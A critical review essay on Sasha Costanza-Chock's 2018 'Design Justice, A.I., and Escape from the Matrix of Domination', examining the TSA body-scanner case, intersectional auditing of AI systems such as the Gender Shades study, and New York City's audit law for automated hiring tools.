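# Sasha Costanza-Chock's essay "Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination" (2018)

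## The essay, its occasion and its argument

*Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination* (2018) is an essay by Sasha Costanza-Chock, an activist and media-maker who was then associate professor of civic media at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The *Journal of Design and Science*, a joint venture of the MIT Media Lab and the MIT Press, published it on 16 July 2018. Costanza-Chock claims that artificial intelligence (AI) systems reproduce interlocking inequalities of race, class and gender, and that developers will keep missing the worst harms as long as they look at one inequality at a time. Costanza-Chock asks developers to test for harms to people in several disadvantaged groups at once, and to redesign systems around the experience of the people they hurt.

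### Ito's manifesto and the competition

The essay is a reply to *Resisting Reduction*, a manifesto that Joi Ito, then director of the Media Lab, published in November 2017 and also posted on his own site as *Designing our Complex Future with Machines*. Ito wrote it after a group discussion of *The Human Use of Human Beings* by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. He was arguing against belief in a technological Singularity, in which AI, growing exponentially, will overtake human beings and make everything they have done so far insignificant. Ito calls this belief a religion. He argues that its followers expect computers to solve all remaining problems because they have already solved so many. He also thinks they read too much into early growth, since the start of an S-shaped curve, which eventually levels off, looks a lot like the start of an exponential one.

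The manifesto also discusses value, which is the part Costanza-Chock takes up. Ito begins with metabolism, in which living things trade many molecular "currencies" with no master currency, and this variety produces systems that regulate themselves. He thinks human civilization is simple and fragile by comparison because it runs mainly on money and power, and he likens companies that chase unlimited growth to cancers. He borrows the idea of a fitness function, a measure of how close a solution comes to some aim, from evolutionary theory, and asks whether the fitness functions people now live by suit the systems they belong to. He proposes replacing outside control with "participant design", in which designers count themselves as part of whatever they are changing.

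In February 2018 the journal called for essays responding to the manifesto. Under the rules Ito (2018) posted, entrants submitted a proposal of up to 300 words, and semi-finalists then wrote an essay of 3,000 to 5,000 words. The journal received over 260 proposals and invited 50 full essays, according to MIT ACT, the university's program in art, culture and technology. After a double-blind review, the judges chose ten winners, the most the rules allowed. Each winning essay earned $10,000, according to the MIT News article *Reveling in a complex, unknowable future*.

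Costanza-Chock's essay was one of ten winners, though readers often take it for the only one. MIT's department of comparative media studies and writing probably contributed to this impression by introducing its copy as "the essay competition winner". Other winning essays discussed Indigenous thought about machines and what technologists could learn from social workers. The organizers planned a book for 2019, but it came out in 2021 as *Against Reduction*, by Arista, Costanza-Chock and colleagues.

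### The vocabulary

Most of the essay's terms come from feminist thought, and Black feminist thought above all.

Cisnormativity is the assumption that everyone's gender matches the sex they were assigned at birth. A security officer's screen is cisnormative when it has only a male button and a female button, and the software treats any body that differs from the chosen type as suspicious.

Intersectionality is the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's idea that race, gender and other grounds of disadvantage can combine to cause harms that are missed when each is considered separately. Suppose an employer hires white women and Black men but turns away every Black woman. The statistics on women and on Black workers both look fine. Crenshaw introduced the term in 1989 to criticize courts that had treated race and gender separately in roughly this way.

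The matrix of domination is the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins's term for interlocking systems of oppression, including race, class and gender. Costanza-Chock calls it closely linked to Crenshaw's concept of intersectionality. The two differ mostly in emphasis, since intersectionality focuses on people who face several disadvantages together, while the matrix of domination describes the whole system, including the advantages it gives people. Costanza-Chock's own experience at the airport illustrates both. Their gender presentation makes a body search almost certain, but because they are white, a US citizen and employed at MIT, they need not fear detention or deportation during it.

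Situated knowledge is the view that all knowledge is partial and comes from some social position, and that people harmed by a system can see things about it that others miss. Costanza-Chock writes that most trans travelers know body scanners work with two genders, because the machines flag them, and that most other travelers don't know this. Costanza-Chock offers no survey to support this claim, but it is easy to believe.

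Design justice is an approach based on asking who benefits from a design, who bears its burdens and who takes part in it, and on putting the people whom design usually harms at the center. Designers applying it to a hospital's booking app would find out which patients now get seen sooner, which cannot use the app at all, and whether any of the latter had a say in its design. In *Design Justice* (2018), a conference paper written six weeks before the essay appeared, Costanza-Chock described the approach as both a field of theory and practice and a growing social movement. The paper adds the aim of recognizing the design traditions that communities already have.

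### The argument in three parts

Costanza-Chock opens with an incident at the Detroit airport in June 2017, when a body scanner flagged them and an officer searched them. Costanza-Chock takes the episode to show that people experience automated decision systems differently depending on who they are, and that developers should redesign such systems based on the experience of the people the systems harm.

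Costanza-Chock then uses theory to explain why the airport case is not an isolated one. Most professional design processes, according to Costanza-Chock, do not consider inequality at all, and technologists who do consider it "nearly always" look at a single attribute, such as race or gender. They therefore overlook people who are disadvantaged in several ways at once.

In the last part, Costanza-Chock turns to people already working on these problems. Some of the efforts are decades old, including the Appropriate Technology movement, which wanted local and sustainable technology for poorer countries, and Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which in the 1980s urged computer scientists to keep their work out of the nuclear arms race. Costanza-Chock also lists many newer centers and campaigns, such as the Data Justice Lab in Cardiff and Coding Rights in Latin America. The argument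 is more radical in this part. Costanza-Chock wants to go beyond fairness and inclusion to "autonomy and sovereignty", and asks what AI would look like if its makers built it to support Indigenous knowledge. They draw on the anthropologist Arturo Escobar, who holds that most design today spreads one way of living and erases others. The essay closes with the ten principles of the Design Justice Network, a group of designers and community organizers, and a plea to follow them.

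Costanza-Chock argues that designers build social norms into technical systems and the procedures around them, whether or not they mean to. Those norms are part of interlocking systems of oppression, so burdens accumulate on people subject to several of these systems at once. Current design processes cannot detect these combined burdens because they check at most one attribute. The people who bear the burdens also know things about the technical systems that designers do not. Costanza-Chock concludes that developers should look for combined harms and put the people who suffer them at the center of design.

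These premises are not equally well supported. The claim about built-in norms is supported by a worked case, and the claim that burdens pile up is supported by Crenshaw's legal scholarship and a study of commercial face-analysis software. The claim that design processes "nearly always" look at one attribute is Costanza-Chock's own judgment, without a count of design processes to support it. Costanza-Chock also appeals to situated knowledge, and states but does not pursue the consequence that if all knowledge is partial, so is the knowledge of those whom a system harms. That is a good reason to bring them in early, but it gives no guidance when two such groups want different designs.

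### Agreement and disagreement with Ito

Costanza-Chock calls Ito's intervention timely, shares his worry about AI that serves only efficiency and profit, and finds his "participant design" close in spirit to the network's principles. But they argue that his analysis does not go far enough. Applying Ito's criticism of reduction to his own argument, they warn readers not to "reduce" the planet's ecological crisis to capitalism as its only cause, and ask them to look at white supremacy and heteropatriarchy (rule by men, with heterosexuality as the norm) as well.

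The essay's criticism of Ito is partly fair. "Capitalism alone" is a little narrower than what he wrote, because he names power alongside money as a master currency and treats free-market capitalism as one setting for a deeper faith in endless growth. But he says almost nothing about race or gender. The nearest he comes is a passage on eugenics, which he uses as an example of bad reductionist science.

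Costanza-Chock's argument also has a gap. The warning is about the causes of an *ecological* crisis, but they never show how racism or patriarchy contributes to one. Their evidence concerns employment law, software and immigration. It supports a different, more modest claim that is enough for the argument about AI, namely that the profit motive alone does not explain why AI systems harm some people so much more than others. An employer or scanner manufacturer that sought only profit would have no obvious reason to treat Black women or trans travelers worse.

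### Collins's three levels

Costanza-Chock connects the theory to actual systems using a scheme from Collins's book *Black Feminist Thought*. In this scheme, people experience and resist oppression at the levels of personal biography, the group or community, and social institutions.

The personal example is a small one, a website's sign-up menu with only two genders, which affirms some people's identities and denies others'.

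Costanza-Chock's example at the community level is Facebook, whose moderation rules, they write, protected white men but not Black children. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, had reported this in 2017 from internal training slides, where "white men" was the right answer to a question about which of three groups the company shielded from hate speech. Facebook's list of protected traits included race and sex but not age, so adding "children" to "black" produced an unprotected "subset". Facebook's head of policy replied that rules for a global community do not always lead to perfect outcomes. The example fits the theory even better than Costanza-Chock acknowledges, because people with a combination of traits lost a protection that one of the traits would have given them. It is weaker as evidence about AI, because the slides trained human reviewers. Costanza-Chock uses them to cast doubt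 on Mark Zuckerberg's assurance to Congress that AI could deal with hate speech, which works only if the software would inherit the same rules.

Costanza-Chock's institutional example is a Department of Homeland Security plan to score immigrants based on their public social media. The essay reports that the department sought bids for a system to predict who would be a good or a bad immigrant, dropped the idea after protests because it was beyond "present day capabilities", and decided to hire 180 people to monitor profiles by hand. Journalists and advocates documented nearly all of this. Documents quoted in The Intercept's *These Are the Technology Firms Lining Up to Build Trump's "Extreme Vetting" Program* (2017) show that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency in charge, wanted software to estimate an applicant's "probability of becoming a positively contributing member of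 society". ICE dropped the automated scoring in May 2018, after a campaign that the Brennan Center described in *ICE Abandons Efforts for Social Media Vetting Algorithm* (2018). Sharma's *The National Vetting Enterprise* (2019) confirms the figure of 180 analysts.

Costanza-Chock describes the analysts as working from a list of about 100,000 people, but the program's outline projected that it would identify 10,000 high-risk visa holders a year, according to Route Fifty's *Extreme digital vetting of visitors to the U.S. moves forward* (2017). The first figure may count the people watched and the second the people flagged.

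Later evidence favors Costanza-Chock's account of why the plan changed. At the time, ICE said only that it could find no "out of the box" product. But an ICE official attributed the change to "significant pushback", including from Congress, in an internal email that the digital-rights group EFF obtained through a lawsuit.

Costanza-Chock concludes from the case that visa allocation "has always been an algorithm", one that people in power designed to suit their priorities. There is some support for this in what happened next. ICE went on using the same criteria with human screeners, as Human Rights Watch noted in *US Immigration Officials Pull Plug on High-Tech 'Extreme Vetting'* (2018), so removing the software left much of the policy in place. But the conclusion depends on a very wide sense of "algorithm" that covers statutes, executive orders and clerks. If the word is used that way, AI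 developers couldn't fix a good part of what Costanza-Chock objects to.

### Everyday erasure and the Singularity

Costanza-Chock gives the Singularity, Ito's main target, only half a sentence, just after the airport story. Costanza-Chock worries that AI will "erase those of us on the margins", perhaps in a spectacular Singularity but "far more likely" through small reductions that people experience repeatedly in everyday interactions with AI systems. This is the essay's only comparison between kinds of AI risk.

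Costanza-Chock asserts this comparison without arguing for it. The phrase "far more likely" appears in a parenthesis, with no estimate, time span or source. The essay's examples support one side of the comparison, since a scanner that flags trans travelers is an everyday harm that was already happening in 2017. But Costanza-Chock offers no support for their view of how likely a Singularity is. They could have used Ito's point about S-shaped curves, though it shows only that growth may level off, not how far AI gets before it does.

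The comparison also does not settle which danger deserves more attention. Someone could agree that everyday erasure is much more likely and still worry more about the Singularity, because it would be worse and impossible to undo. Someone else could answer that harms already under way should come first. Costanza-Chock plainly sympathizes with the second view but does not argue for it.

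## The airport scanner

The airport story is the only case in the essay that Costanza-Chock saw firsthand, and the only one they describe at length. The events are clear enough, but it is harder to tell what the scanner did internally and how often this happens to other people.

### The episode in Detroit

In June 2017 Costanza-Chock was flying home to Boston from the Allied Media Conference, a yearly gathering of media-makers and organizers in Detroit. They grew tense in the security line at Detroit Metro airport because they expected the scanner to flag them, as scanners usually did. A Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officer waved them into a millimeter-wave scanner, a machine that uses radio waves to find objects under clothing. They held their hands above their head while it spun around them, then stepped out to wait. On a screen, yellow blocks marked the suspect areas on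 an outline of a body.

The officer asked Costanza-Chock to consent to a physical search. TSA rules require officers to search people of their own gender, and officers are often unsure who should search Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary and looks feminine. A male officer nearby called out "I'll do it!" and strode over. Costanza-Chock asked whether he was going to ask what they preferred. He paused, apparently angry, and started toward them again, but a female officer stopped him and asked Costanza-Chock what they preferred. Their honest answer would have been "neither", but the procedure did not allow for it. The female officer did the search, looking as uncomfortable as Costanza-Chock felt, while the people in line watched.

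### Two buttons and an alarm either way

TSA turned to body scanners after a passenger tried to blow up a plane in 2009 with plastic explosives in his underwear, which a metal detector could not find. At first, officers looked at images of passengers' bodies. Around 2011, TSA began to replace these images with software that marks suspect areas on a generic outline. This protected passengers' privacy, but an officer now had to press a pink button for female or a blue one for male for each passenger, usually within seconds and based on looks.

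The software needed the button because it could not distinguish a body part from a hidden object. According to Tobin (2018), then policy director of the National Center for Transgender Equality, it relied partly on assumptions about the typical contours of men and women. Tobin told a House subcommittee that it took years to get TSA to confirm this.

If the officer presses "male" for Costanza-Chock, the software marks their chest because their breasts are larger than it allows for in a man. If the officer presses "female", the software marks their groin because it differs from what the software allows for in a woman.

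An officer who presses the wrong button can correct the mistake for most passengers by scanning them again. One officer told ProPublica that when she was unsure, she picked a button, then pointed at the screen and asked, "Did I scan you right?" If the passenger said no, she repeated the scan with the other button. That would not have helped Costanza-Chock, because a second scan would only have moved the alarm to another part of the body.

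Other travelers' experiences support both parts of this reasoning. Several cisgender women told ProPublica that their breasts had set off the alarm after officers scanned them as male, which the women attributed to their short hair or baggy clothes. In September 2017, three months after the Detroit episode, a scanner in Fort Lauderdale flagged the groin of a transgender woman whom ProPublica calls Olivia. Officers took her to a private room and told her that a man would have to search her. She refused, and eventually lowered her skirt and underwear to show that she had no weapon.

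Costanza-Chock first writes that the screen highlighted their chest and groin, but later mentions only the groin. On the two-button account, "female" should produce an alarm at the groin and "male" one at the chest, but neither should produce both. Costanza-Chock may have made a slip, or the account may be too simple, since Tobin describes a transgender man whom officers stopped for "anomalies" in both places. The discrepancy doesn't affect the essay's argument, because any of these alarms would have led to a search.

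### What the essay infers about the software

Costanza-Chock saw the screen and went through the search. They do not say they saw which button the officer pressed, only that officers usually choose "female". Their explanation that the scanner compares passengers with typical male or female bodies is also an inference, though a good one given what TSA eventually confirmed.

The claim about clickworkers has much weaker support. Costanza-Chock writes that "a small army of clickworkers", people paid to do small labeling tasks online, trained the scanner's dataset and risk algorithm. The footnote gives only two surnames, Irani and Dyer-Witheford. When ProPublica asked how the algorithm identified threats, neither TSA nor the manufacturer, L3Harris Technologies, explained. The company said details of its research and development were confidential.

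It is therefore unclear whether the scanner used machine learning. A standard for typical male and female bodies could come from software trained on thousands of labeled scans, or from engineers who measured some volunteers and set the limits by hand. Passengers would notice no difference, because both methods could produce the same alarms in the same places.

The doubt matters because the essay is about AI and opens with this example. If engineers set the limits by hand, the scanner is an automated decision system but hardly an AI system in the usual sense, and it is not an example of biased training data. The example would still support the broader claim about built-in norms, because the two buttons were cisnormative however the limits were set.

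Some TSA officers told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that they had to do extra screening when the machine detected something it could not clear, and that this was not discrimination or profiling. Lead officers at one airport added that anything that differs from the "standard algorithm" sets off an alarm, whatever the passenger's race or religion. This is a fair defense of the officers, but it does not answer Costanza-Chock's complaint that somebody chose the standard and that some people's bodies will always differ from it.

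### How often it happens

No public figure shows how often scanners flagged transgender passengers compared with others. Several figures seem to, but they measure other things.

ProPublica's 2019 investigation found that 298 of the civil rights complaints TSA received from January 2016 through April 2019, or 5%, concerned the screening of transgender people, who make up slightly less than 1% of the population. The true share may be higher, because another 15% of complaints were in a catch-all category, "sex/gender/gender identity – not transgender". TSA had filed Olivia's complaint there and could not say how many others were like hers.

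The 5% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how often scanners flagged transgender people. TSA was screening more than 2 million people a day. If transgender people flew about as often as everyone else, roughly 20,000 of them were screened each day, or about 24 million screenings over the forty months. That is one complaint for every 80,000 screenings, and nobody thinks alarms were that rare. Almost no one who sets off an alarm files a complaint. The 5% therefore depends on how often transgender people flew, how often scanners flagged them, how officers treated them afterwards and how willing they were to complain, and any one of these could make a group's share of complaints large.

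ProPublica also asked transgender and gender-nonconforming people to describe their experiences at checkpoints, and 174 replied. Only 14 of them, or 8%, had filed a complaint with TSA. Many of the others did not know how, feared outing themselves or did not want to relive what had happened. This suggests that the official count misses most bad experiences. But people with a bad experience had more reason to reply, and ProPublica did not survey other travelers, who may complain just as rarely.

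The much larger 2015 U.S. Transgender Survey, conducted by the National Center for Transgender Equality, covered nearly 28,000 transgender adults, 53% of whom had gone through airport security in the previous year. Of those, 43% reported at least one problem there related to being transgender. These problems ranged from officers using the wrong pronoun to pat-downs by an officer of the wrong gender. Tobin acknowledged that the survey did not ask about scanners specifically, though alarms were the problem her organization heard about most. The 43% figure is good evidence that many transgender people were treated badly at checkpoints, but it does not show how much of this was due to the scanners.

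The best evidence about the scanner comes from the people who operated it. For a report published in 2022, GAO staff visited four airports and held 12 discussion groups with screening officers. Officers in every group and supervisors at every airport said the scanners frequently alarmed on certain passengers, according to GAO's later testimony to Congress (Sherman 2023, *Aviation Security*). They named transgender passengers, people in religious headwear and people with certain hairstyles, such as the heavy braids that some Black women wear. The officers had no obvious reason to exaggerate and saw far more passengers than any advocate could, but their reports of frequent alarms do not give a rate.

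TSA could not supply one. GAO found that TSA had never collected data on whether its practices sent some groups to extra screening more often than others, and recommended that it start. TSA agreed and designed a new form to record the cause and length of any extra screening, along with details such as the passenger's risk status, use of a wheelchair and number of companions. Officials did not list gender, race or religion among the items. Without them, TSA could use the form to identify false alarms but not to determine which groups they affected. By mid-October 2023, GAO had received no documentation of the data.

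The gap also affects Costanza-Chock's claim that transgender travelers who are also people of color, Muslim, immigrants or disabled carry a double or triple burden. The officers' remarks make part of this easy to believe, since a Black transgender woman with braids could set off the scanner at the head as well as the groin. But the evidence covers each group separately, and Costanza-Chock tells developers not to settle for evidence of that kind.

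### The new software

TSA knew about the problem before the Detroit episode and had invited companies to propose solutions a month earlier, in May 2017. In 2019 L3Harris told ProPublica that it was developing technology that would work without "gender-specific images", but gave no date.

TSA (2022) announced that it had received $18.6 million to develop, test and install new software that would replace the "gender-based" system and be more accurate. Until the software was ready, officers were to use less invasive checks on certain passengers who set off the scanner in a sensitive area. By June 2023 TSA had installed the new algorithm at about 340 airports. It was designed to let officers press a single "scan" button instead of judging each passenger's gender.

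TSA says the new algorithm halved false alarms, which are alerts when there is no prohibited item. The exact figure calls for some caution, because TSA's *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming* page gave 50% as the expected reduction before the rollout, and its *transgender passengers* page gave 50% as the result afterwards. An independent measurement would be unlikely to match a forecast so closely.

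Other data support the same conclusion, however. In TSA's 2022 assessment, about 52% of passengers received a pat-down. At 20 airports with the new software, the share was 25 to 27% in May and June 2023, according to preliminary results that TSA gave GAO.

These figures cover all passengers, so they provide very little information about transgender passengers. If transgender people are about 1% of passengers and every one of them had set off an alarm before, eliminating those alarms would have lowered the overall share by only one percentage point. The share fell by about 26 points, so nearly all the people the new software spared a pat-down must have been cisgender. The software probably helped transgender passengers too, because it no longer compared them with a male or female standard an officer had picked, but TSA has not published a figure for them.

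The change still supports Costanza-Chock's argument. The new software shows that the two buttons were a design choice, though they could earlier have seemed necessary for security because the machine needed some idea of what a body looks like. After dropping them, TSA reported fewer false alarms. It had also expected better detection of real threats, but outsiders cannot check this because the standards are classified. The improvement does not prove that the buttons had caused the errors, since TSA replaced the whole algorithm at once, but it does show that a scanner can work more accurately than before without them.

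The history also supports the essay's point about situated knowledge. Tobin's organization objected to the buttons as soon as they appeared, about twelve years before TSA got rid of them, and its members could see the flaw because they kept setting off the alarm. TSA called its 2022 measures "a direct result of close partnership with community stakeholders", and although an agency has reasons to be polite in a press release, the chronology supports that account.

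### The staffing rule

Costanza-Chock had also objected to the rule that assigns a male or female officer to each search. The new software did not change this rule, and in 2025 TSA made it stricter.

On 7 February 2025, TSA barred transgender officers from patting down passengers to comply with an executive order by President Trump that recognizes only two sexes, male and female, and calls them unchangeable. Until then, officers had done pat-downs in line with their gender identity. Under the new policy, pat-downs depend on "both the traveler's and officer's biological sex", according to internal documents obtained by the Associated Press (*Lawsuit challenges TSA's ban on transgender officers conducting pat-downs*, 2025).

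The policy is less strict for passengers than this wording suggests. Under the same documents, officers are to go by a passenger's appearance or, if the passenger corrects them, by the sex the passenger declares. This is close to the earlier practice, in which travelers could state their gender identity and ask for an officer of that gender. Officers must tell passengers who say they are neither male nor female that an officer "of the same sex" has to do the search. Costanza-Chock would have got much the same answer in Detroit, but it is now a written instruction.

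With better software, the staffing rule applies less often, because a passenger who sets off no alarm usually needs no search. Better software does not help people who decline the scanner or cannot use it for medical reasons, because the rule still applies to the full pat-down they need each time.

Danielle Mittereder, a transgender officer at Dulles airport near Washington, sued over the ban in November 2025, arguing that it is sex discrimination in employment. Her *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the ban also affects passengers. According to the complaint, TSA has far fewer female officers than male ones, so her female colleagues have had to leave other tasks to do her searches. The complaint also alleges that six days after the ban began, a woman in a wheelchair had to wait while an officer looked for somebody else to search her, and the woman demanded to know why it was taking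 so long. Sheldon Jacobson, an airport security researcher, told the Associated Press that major delays were unlikely because so few officers are transgender. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees TSA, says the policy protects travelers' comfort and safety.

The judge refused to dismiss the case in March 2026. Both sides asked in September for a ruling without a trial, and the court scheduled a hearing for 6 November. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Mittereder v. Noem* listed no decision as of 16 November. A victory for Mittereder would restore transgender officers' duties, but passengers would still have to choose between a man and a woman.

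In May 2025, TSA replaced "gender" with "sex" throughout its regulations (*Terminology Relating to Sex; Technical Amendments*, 2025). The affected passages concern identity cards, flight reservations and background checks, not scanners or pat-downs, and TSA says the new wording has no substantive effect. The agency added that it was still assessing its need for information about people's sex and would deal with specific uses separately.

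It is unclear whether airports still use the gender-neutral algorithm in late 2026. TSA said it was in place in July 2024, and the Associated Press did not mention any change to the scanners in its report on the 2025 policy. The only sign of a reversal is an August 2026 podcast episode, TransPreacher's *Flying while trans*, with a subtitle about the "return" of a humiliating TSA practice. The subtitle does not name the practice, which could be the old buttons or just as easily something about pat-downs.

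## What the essay asks of AI developers

Costanza-Chock wants AI developers to replace single-axis audits, which test a system's error rates for one attribute at a time, with intersectional audits, which test them for groups defined by several attributes, such as Black women. Costanza-Chock also wants developers to follow the ten principles of the Design Justice Network. A company could carry out the audits with better-labeled data and a longer table of results, but following the principles would change who decides what it builds.

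### Three lawsuits and their statistics

The argument for intersectional audits comes from employment law. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) discusses three suits that Black women brought under Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans discrimination at work.

In the first case, five Black women sued General Motors. The company had hired no Black women before 1964, and when it later laid people off by seniority, every Black woman hired after 1970 lost her job. The court let the plaintiffs sue over race or over sex, "but not a combination of both". It found no sex discrimination, because General Motors had hired women, all of them white, for years before 1964. The court dismissed the race claim and suggested that the plaintiffs join another suit against the company. Costanza-Chock writes that the court found too little evidence of discrimination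 against Black people in general, but Crenshaw reports no such finding.

The second court took the opposite approach. A Black woman named Moore accused Hughes Helicopters of discrimination in promotions. In 1979 men held 98.2% of the company's highest-level jobs. But because Moore had complained of discrimination as a Black woman, the court would not let her represent all women or use the figures for women as a whole. She had to prove her case with the figures for Black women alone. There were so few of them that promoting only two would have given them their expected share of supervisors' jobs, and the court would not infer discrimination from so small a shortfall.

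In the third case, two Black women sued the pharmaceutical company Travenol on behalf of all Black employees at one plant. The court narrowed the class to Black women, found extensive racial discrimination and awarded them back pay and seniority, but gave Black men nothing. Costanza-Chock mistakenly says the women won damages "as women", but the finding was about race. The women did better than Moore partly because the court let them use figures on race for the whole plant.

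Crenshaw admits that her complaints may look inconsistent, since one court lumped Black women together with white women and another set them apart. She answers that discrimination can reach Black women from several directions, as cars can enter an intersection from any side. Auditors should therefore report both intersectional and single-axis figures, which is a slightly different lesson from the one Costanza-Chock draws. Intersectional figures would have helped the women at General Motors, but Moore needed single-axis figures and lost because she could not use them.

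### What a single-axis audit can miss

Here is an invented example. A system makes decisions about four groups of 100 people each, with these error rates:

| | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| White | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| Black and white together | 15% | 15% | 15% |

A system can fail Black women five times as often as Black men and still pass separate audits by race and gender. An auditor who compares Black with white people could find a 15% failure rate in both groups, and so could an auditor who compares women with men.

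The example works only because white men do exactly as badly as Black women. When the four groups are the same size, the gap between Black and white people plus the gap between women and men always equals the gap between Black women and white men. In the situation Costanza-Chock has in mind, Black women do worst and white men do best, so at least one single-axis audit must show a gap. That gap may still be far smaller than the one between Black women and white men, and the audit won't show which group does worst.

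That is roughly what happened in the study the essay relies on. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned faces, so they built a new one from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the study then divided into darker and lighter. The programs, as they stood in April and May 2017, had these error rates:

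| Program | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Single-axis audits would have found disparities in all three systems. Error rates were 8.1 to 20.6 percentage points higher for women than for men, and 11.8 to 19.2 points higher for darker faces than for lighter ones. The intersectional figures show more precisely what was wrong. An auditor who looked only at skin type would have concluded that Face++ did poorly on dark skin in general, but it did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men. It did poorly on women, especially darker-skinned women. An engineer who responded to the skin-type results by adding photographs of darker-skinned men would have wasted the effort.

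Lower-quality photographs from some parliaments could have caused part of the gap in error rates, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison using only South African members, whose photographs were consistent and whose skin types varied most. Error rates were again highest for darker-skinned women, between 23.8% and 36.0%.

These numbers are now out of date. Raji and Buolamwini tested the same companies again in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 2% at Microsoft, 4% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon, which the first study had not covered, was at 31%. Publishing an intersectional audit seems to have led the companies it named to improve their systems, but there was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could be ordinary technical progress.

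Costanza-Chock says the study shows that "facial recognition systems are biased". The study tested gender classification, and Buolamwini and Gebru left identification, the task of recognizing whose face is in a picture, to future work. The US standards agency NIST did some of that work in 2019 and found higher rates of false matches for Black women in searches of a photo database. That finding supports the essay's broader claim more directly than the study it cites.

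The study also fits badly with the essay's opening, where Costanza-Chock spends several pages objecting to a machine that divides people into male and female. The study's labels are binary too, and the researchers assigned them from names, titles such as Mr. or Ms., and appearance. Buolamwini and Gebru concede that the companies' two categories are "reductionist" and do not address transgender identities. A gender classifier with no errors in any of the four groups would pass the intersectional audit Costanza-Chock calls for and still have no correct label for Costanza-Chock. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would retire gender classification from its face service. That decision fits the first part of the essay better than any improvement in accuracy would, and an audit of error rates could not have shown a need for it.

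### Too many groups, too few people

Ten yes-or-no attributes make 1,024 combinations, and most of these groups will be tiny in any real data set. If a system makes 5 errors on 20 people, its observed error rate is 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 49%. With 25 errors on 100 people, the range narrows to about 17% to 35%. An auditor who tests all 1,024 groups at the usual 5% significance level should also expect about 51 of them to look different by chance alone. Moore's lawyers faced the problem of small groups in court long before anyone audited software for bias.

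Computer scientists have worked on this problem. In *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018), Kearns, Neel and colleagues start from a case much like the invented one above and offer an algorithm that searches a large family of groups for the worst-treated, so that nobody has to list them all. Their measure weights each gap by the size of the group, which keeps flukes in small groups from dominating but also means that severe harm to very few people hardly counts. Another approach estimates all the groups together, using data from larger groups to inform the estimates for small ones that share an attribute. This makes the estimates steadier, but it pulls the figure for Black women toward what the figures for women and for Black people would predict, and Crenshaw's point was that such predictions can be wrong.

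I don't expect either method to make an audit of a thousand groups work, and developers rarely need one. They can ask people who have trouble with a system which combinations to test, and collect enough data on those. Developers can predict some harms without measuring an error rate. Anyone who knew about the scanner's two buttons could have worked out what would happen to Costanza-Chock.

### When the audit becomes the whole of it

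Other critics think audits of this kind are too limited. In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) reviewed 30 AI fairness papers that cite scholarship on intersectionality. They checked each paper against six themes from that scholarship, including social justice, power and social context. Most of the papers reduced intersectionality to improving a fairness metric across demographic subgroups. Few discussed the society in which people would use the system, and those that mentioned power mostly used the term for choices made while building the model.

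The standard was generous, since a paper got credit for a theme if it answered one guiding question about it, even implicitly. But the sample came from a single Google Scholar search, and only 11 of the 30 papers had three readers, so the result shows a tendency but is not a reliable estimate of the rate.

Ovalle and colleagues cite Costanza-Chock as an ally and do not reject subgroup metrics, but their criticism applies to part of the essay because Costanza-Chock defines an audit in terms of error rates. A model that predicts which tenants a landlord should turn away could be equally accurate for every group and still leave all of them worse off.

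### New York's audit law

New York City has made a version of the first demand mandatory. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote the detailed requirements. Its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to compute an "impact ratio", which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. They must do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, but the city's law sets no passing mark.

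The duty does not cover disability, age or other attributes. The model tables have rows only for male and female, so a nonbinary applicant would presumably fall into the "unknown" group, which auditors count but leave out of the ratios.

Auditors may also omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, if they explain why and publish the group's size and selection rate. In the rule's own example of 2,571 applicants, no ratio for sex alone or race alone falls below 0.8, but the intersectional ratio for Native American women is 0.789. There are 17 of them, or 0.7% of the data, so an auditor could leave out the only ratio below 0.8. This supports Costanza-Chock's argument for intersectional audits. But the tool selected seven of those women, and selecting one more would have raised the ratio to about 0.90, which supports the statisticians who distrust small groups.

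Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. All these low ratios were in tables on race or intersectional categories, so an employer who compared only men with women would have missed them. *Auditing the Audits* does not report how often the intersectional table revealed a problem that the race table had missed, which is the figure needed to test the essay's claim.

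Missing data makes even these results doubtful. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits they outnumbered those who had. The 2% exception often excluded Native Hawaiian and Native American applicants from the results.

Employers are also largely free to decide that the law does not cover their tool. As a result, outsiders cannot tell whether an employer that posts no audit is breaking the law, the problem that gives Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) its title. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies and knew of no enforcement action.

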